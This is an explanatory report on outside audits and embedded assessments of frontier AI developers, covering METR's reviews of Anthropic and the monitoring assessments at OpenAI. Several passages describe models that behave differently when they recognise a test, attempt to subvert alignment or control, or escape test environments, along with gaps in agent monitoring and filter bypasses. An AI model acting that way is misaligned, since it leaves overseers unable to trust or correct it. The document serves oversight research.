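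The timetable makes such a report unlikely at the first meeting. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the committee is due to meet, and even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the meeting, so a company that uses all the time allowed will have almost no record of compliance with them for its directors to review.

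## How outsiders check a company's own audit

An outside auditor hired under the White House accord will probably start with what the company has written about itself. She has to test this material, because summarising it adds little. Suppose she receives the hypothetical report on 64 model launches, in which the internal auditor found that one launch lacked the required approval and that the signatories had approved seven before the last test results came in.

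### Testing a finished report

The outsider can re-read the evidence to see whether it supports the conclusions, and rerun the script that compared the signatures with the launch dates. She can also repeat some of the internal auditor's checks. The internal auditor reported that both people had signed the risk assessments for 61 launches in time, so the outsider picks 15 of those files at random and checks them again. If the internal auditor was wrong about six of the 61, she has about an 83% chance of finding at least one of the errors. A single error would be reason enough to recheck all 61.

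The outside reviewer has to choose the sample of 15 files herself, because the company could pick files without problems. Like the internal auditor, she should take the list of launches from the deployment system. Interviews help with what nobody wrote down. The product director and the head of safety remembered the same phone call differently, so she might ask the engineers on duty that Friday what they had been told.

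METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the evidence in part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing a staff survey about use of the model, among other evidence. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also considered the survey too small, and the answer options too coarse, to show much about the risk.

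METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of any public report of such automation supported it. Based only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed this weakness in the report's evidence.

Anthropic was expected to correct the public version of its report, so METR published two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated the corrections. It advised readers to use the first review. Other assessors should also publish a review of the version they first receive, since otherwise a company could fix its mistakes in private and get a review that doesn't mention them.

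### Why access to outputs is not enough

Anyone with a customer account can send a model questions and read its answers. This is called black-box access, and it is enough to repeat some of a company's tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains why an auditor needs more access than this. With black-box access alone, an auditor finds only the failures that her questions happen to trigger, and often can't tell which part of the system produced an answer. If a chatbot refuses to give instructions for making a poison, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the question. If it was the filter, anyone who gets around it may get the instructions.

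An auditor with white-box access can examine the model's weights and internal calculations. She can search them for inputs that make the model fail, or briefly retrain a copy to see whether the model has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see material from outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results. They think companies can reduce the security risk of this access through technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on site.

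Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this access is too late or too limited. A model may do harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo adds that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version couldn't have caught it. This is a good example, though Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator.

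### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) makes the proposal closest to a conventional external audit. An independent party would assess whether a frontier AI developer follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to control the risks. In the launch example, a compliance review would report the Friday launch but not the seven early signatures, because the rule allowed those.

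They expect such reviews to make companies more likely to comply and to give assurance to people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks are the expense, possible damage to the company's reputation, and the risk that secrets leak through the reviewer. They suggest that companies can reduce these problems by copying the practices of other industries. They also propose minimal, more ambitious, and comprehensive versions of the review.

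A company that commissions a review has to decide who will do it and when, what the reviewers may see and publish, how they will judge compliance, and what happens if the company fails. That last decision is easy to neglect, but unless the company agrees beforehand to delay a launch after a failed review, the reviewers can only record the failure.

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews. In December, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance of compliance with frontier safety frameworks.

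### Levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could mean that an auditor spent two weeks testing a chatbot or a year reviewing the company's records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

A level 1 (limited assurance) audit typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditors can query several versions of the model under different settings and see limited internal information about the system and the decisions behind it.

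Level 2, moderate assurance, takes months and also covers the company's practices. Auditors can partly inspect the models' internals, remove all safeguards to see how the models behave without them, and interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. They read samples of training and test logs, records of how the company allocates its computing power, information on past incidents, and unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Level 4, the highest, would require continuous checking that works even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

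In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR acknowledged after the review that its methods would not have been robust against a developer who tried to game the process.

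### METR at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published two reports on 5 November.

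METR, one outside reviewer, checked Anthropic's August risk report and also read the private version. In the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two.

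METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", was consistent with that figure but understated how close Anthropic was to a doubling, the threshold its policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

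METR found this because it had both versions of the report and the numbers behind them. Nobody could have found it by testing Claude. The public had only the August wording until November.

In the other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. In METR's main analysis, scores on a combined set of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

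Internal data made a large difference in judging the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that reading very hard to sustain. METR had deep access, but it neither asked to try those models nor got access to them, so it analysed Anthropic's scores without repeating the measurements.

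Readers can dispute the benchmark analysis, which METR published, but not the rest, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions and included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it still wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

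Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

### The assessors at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent three weeks at OpenAI examining how the company monitors its internal AI agents. They found that some of the agents' traffic was not monitored, and OpenAI withheld much of their report, according to Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026). METR lists the work as red-teaming, which means attacking a safeguard to see if it holds, and lists a similar study at Anthropic.

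Unmonitored traffic produces no alerts, so an internal auditor would need an independent record of all the traffic to notice this kind of problem.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets out protocols on matters such as scope, disputes, talks with employees and conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

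Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors, during training, evaluations and internal use. They will also examine whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the narrower job of reviewing whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The review will last six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) gives the terms in unusual detail, which allows a comparison with METR's work at Anthropic.

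| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal data and interviews; since October, employee-like access for six staff | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Limits on access | Anthropic could decline individual requests during the autumn assessment | OpenAI decides on further requests and must approve the staff |
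| Scope | How far AI is speeding up research, with methods under METR's sole control | OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as agreed with the company |
| Pay | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control, but may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | METR may disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Transluce may disclose whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

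The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. Apollo argues for embedded evaluators partly because of what models do inside the company before release. Transluce will be able to examine at least one such model but cannot tell the public what it found. METR, by contrast, could publish conclusions that drew on Anthropic's unreleased models.

Transluce can bypass OpenAI's managers. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redaction to the same committee. It will also publish any requests for access that OpenAI refused, such as a request for a particular set of transcripts, so readers will know what the assessment couldn't examine.

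In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access to OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praises the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which may bring access closer to what Altman promised.

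Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that METR would have employee-like access and said that it could require narrow redactions to METR's reports but couldn't veto them. For the November assessment, however, METR described a broader right for Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR's next reports should show whether Anthropic redacts more sparingly.

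### How independent the assessors are

Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But METR does its embedded work with company equipment in a company workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It also can't do that work unless the company keeps giving it access.

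In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the standards for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

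Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Gyges is right that the comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, because a bank cannot remove a supervisor for writing a report it dislikes.

METR is still a meaningful check on Anthropic. While the company was preparing to list on the stock market, METR said publicly that a risk report understated an important number. It also criticised the evidence in an earlier report whose conclusion it accepted. METR acted independently in both cases, although it can only embarrass the company and can't force it to act.

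An auditor that refuses payment from the company it audits avoids one conflict of interest but can afford fewer staff. Two and a half people can study one question thoroughly in 11 weeks, but they can't audit a frontier AI developer. What Brundage and colleagues call moderate assurance would also require interviews across several departments and a broader look at company practices. Hiring more staff would require more donors or a fee, and a fee from the audited company would bring the conflict back. A levy on all developers, distributed by a third party, would avoid the worst of that conflict.

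Skilled people are scarce too. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a gap in its methods could affect what the public learns about both. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If METR published a test that another group could repeat, that group could catch METR's mistakes.

### Secrecy and public checking

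One reason companies keep parts of an assessment secret is that publishing them could help people do harm. A detailed public account of what a company's monitoring misses would help people evade it, so OpenAI had good grounds to withhold such details, at least until it had fixed the problem. An assessor can still tell the public how serious the problem was and, later, whether the company fixed it.

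Other information is commercially valuable. Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples, and it defended the November redactions by saying the redacted details could show rivals how to go faster. That is also a safety argument for anyone who thinks, as Amodei does, that AI is advancing too quickly. But the redactions also keep outsiders from examining evidence about Anthropic's own pace. A reader can't tell which motive mattered more, and METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it.

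Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification and auditing has come too early, though she considers both valuable. This is because companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that somebody could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. She argues that researchers will need to debate the evidence in public before they can agree on standards, and that they can't do so if all they have is an assessor's judgement.

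She seems right about the most important questions, such as whether a model is safe, but narrower claims can be audited now. Checking whether two people signed before a launch, or whether a company counted a blank survey answer as a no, doesn't require a new science. An assessor can check such claims while publishing as much evidence as possible on the larger questions.

Publishing redacted passages later could help protect commercial secrets, since a fact about training that would help a rival now may be of little use in two years. The company could give the assessor a hash of each redacted passage, protected by a secret random number as the bank's log entries are, so that anyone could later confirm that the published text was the original. Neither company has adopted this, and it wouldn't help readers who need the information now.

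### What governments would need

A government can obtain evidence withheld from the public without the company's consent. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see METR's full report, and endorses a call by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. Legislators would then see the redacted evidence, though most would need help interpreting it.

In their Carnegie report on California's SB 53, Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 should ease the dilemma by producing evidence that public bodies can check.

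The state has to decide which companies the law should cover and how much detail their frameworks must contain. If a framework commits a company only to "appropriate testing", an inspector has nothing to verify, however much access she has. The state also has to sort incident reports by severity so that it reviews an agent's escape from a test environment before minor faults.

Singer and colleagues also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. METR's work at Anthropic shows how demanding that would be. To judge how fast a company's research is accelerating, officials would need internal benchmark scores, data on computing power and interviews with researchers. They would need these several times a year, because an estimate from August was disputed by November.

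Legal powers are of limited use without people who can exercise them, as New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law suggests. Governments that want to check frontier AI developers will recruit from the same small pool of people as the companies and the assessors. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another contributor to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under SB 53. Such moves spread expertise, but a government would need rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people to trust its findings more than the company's.
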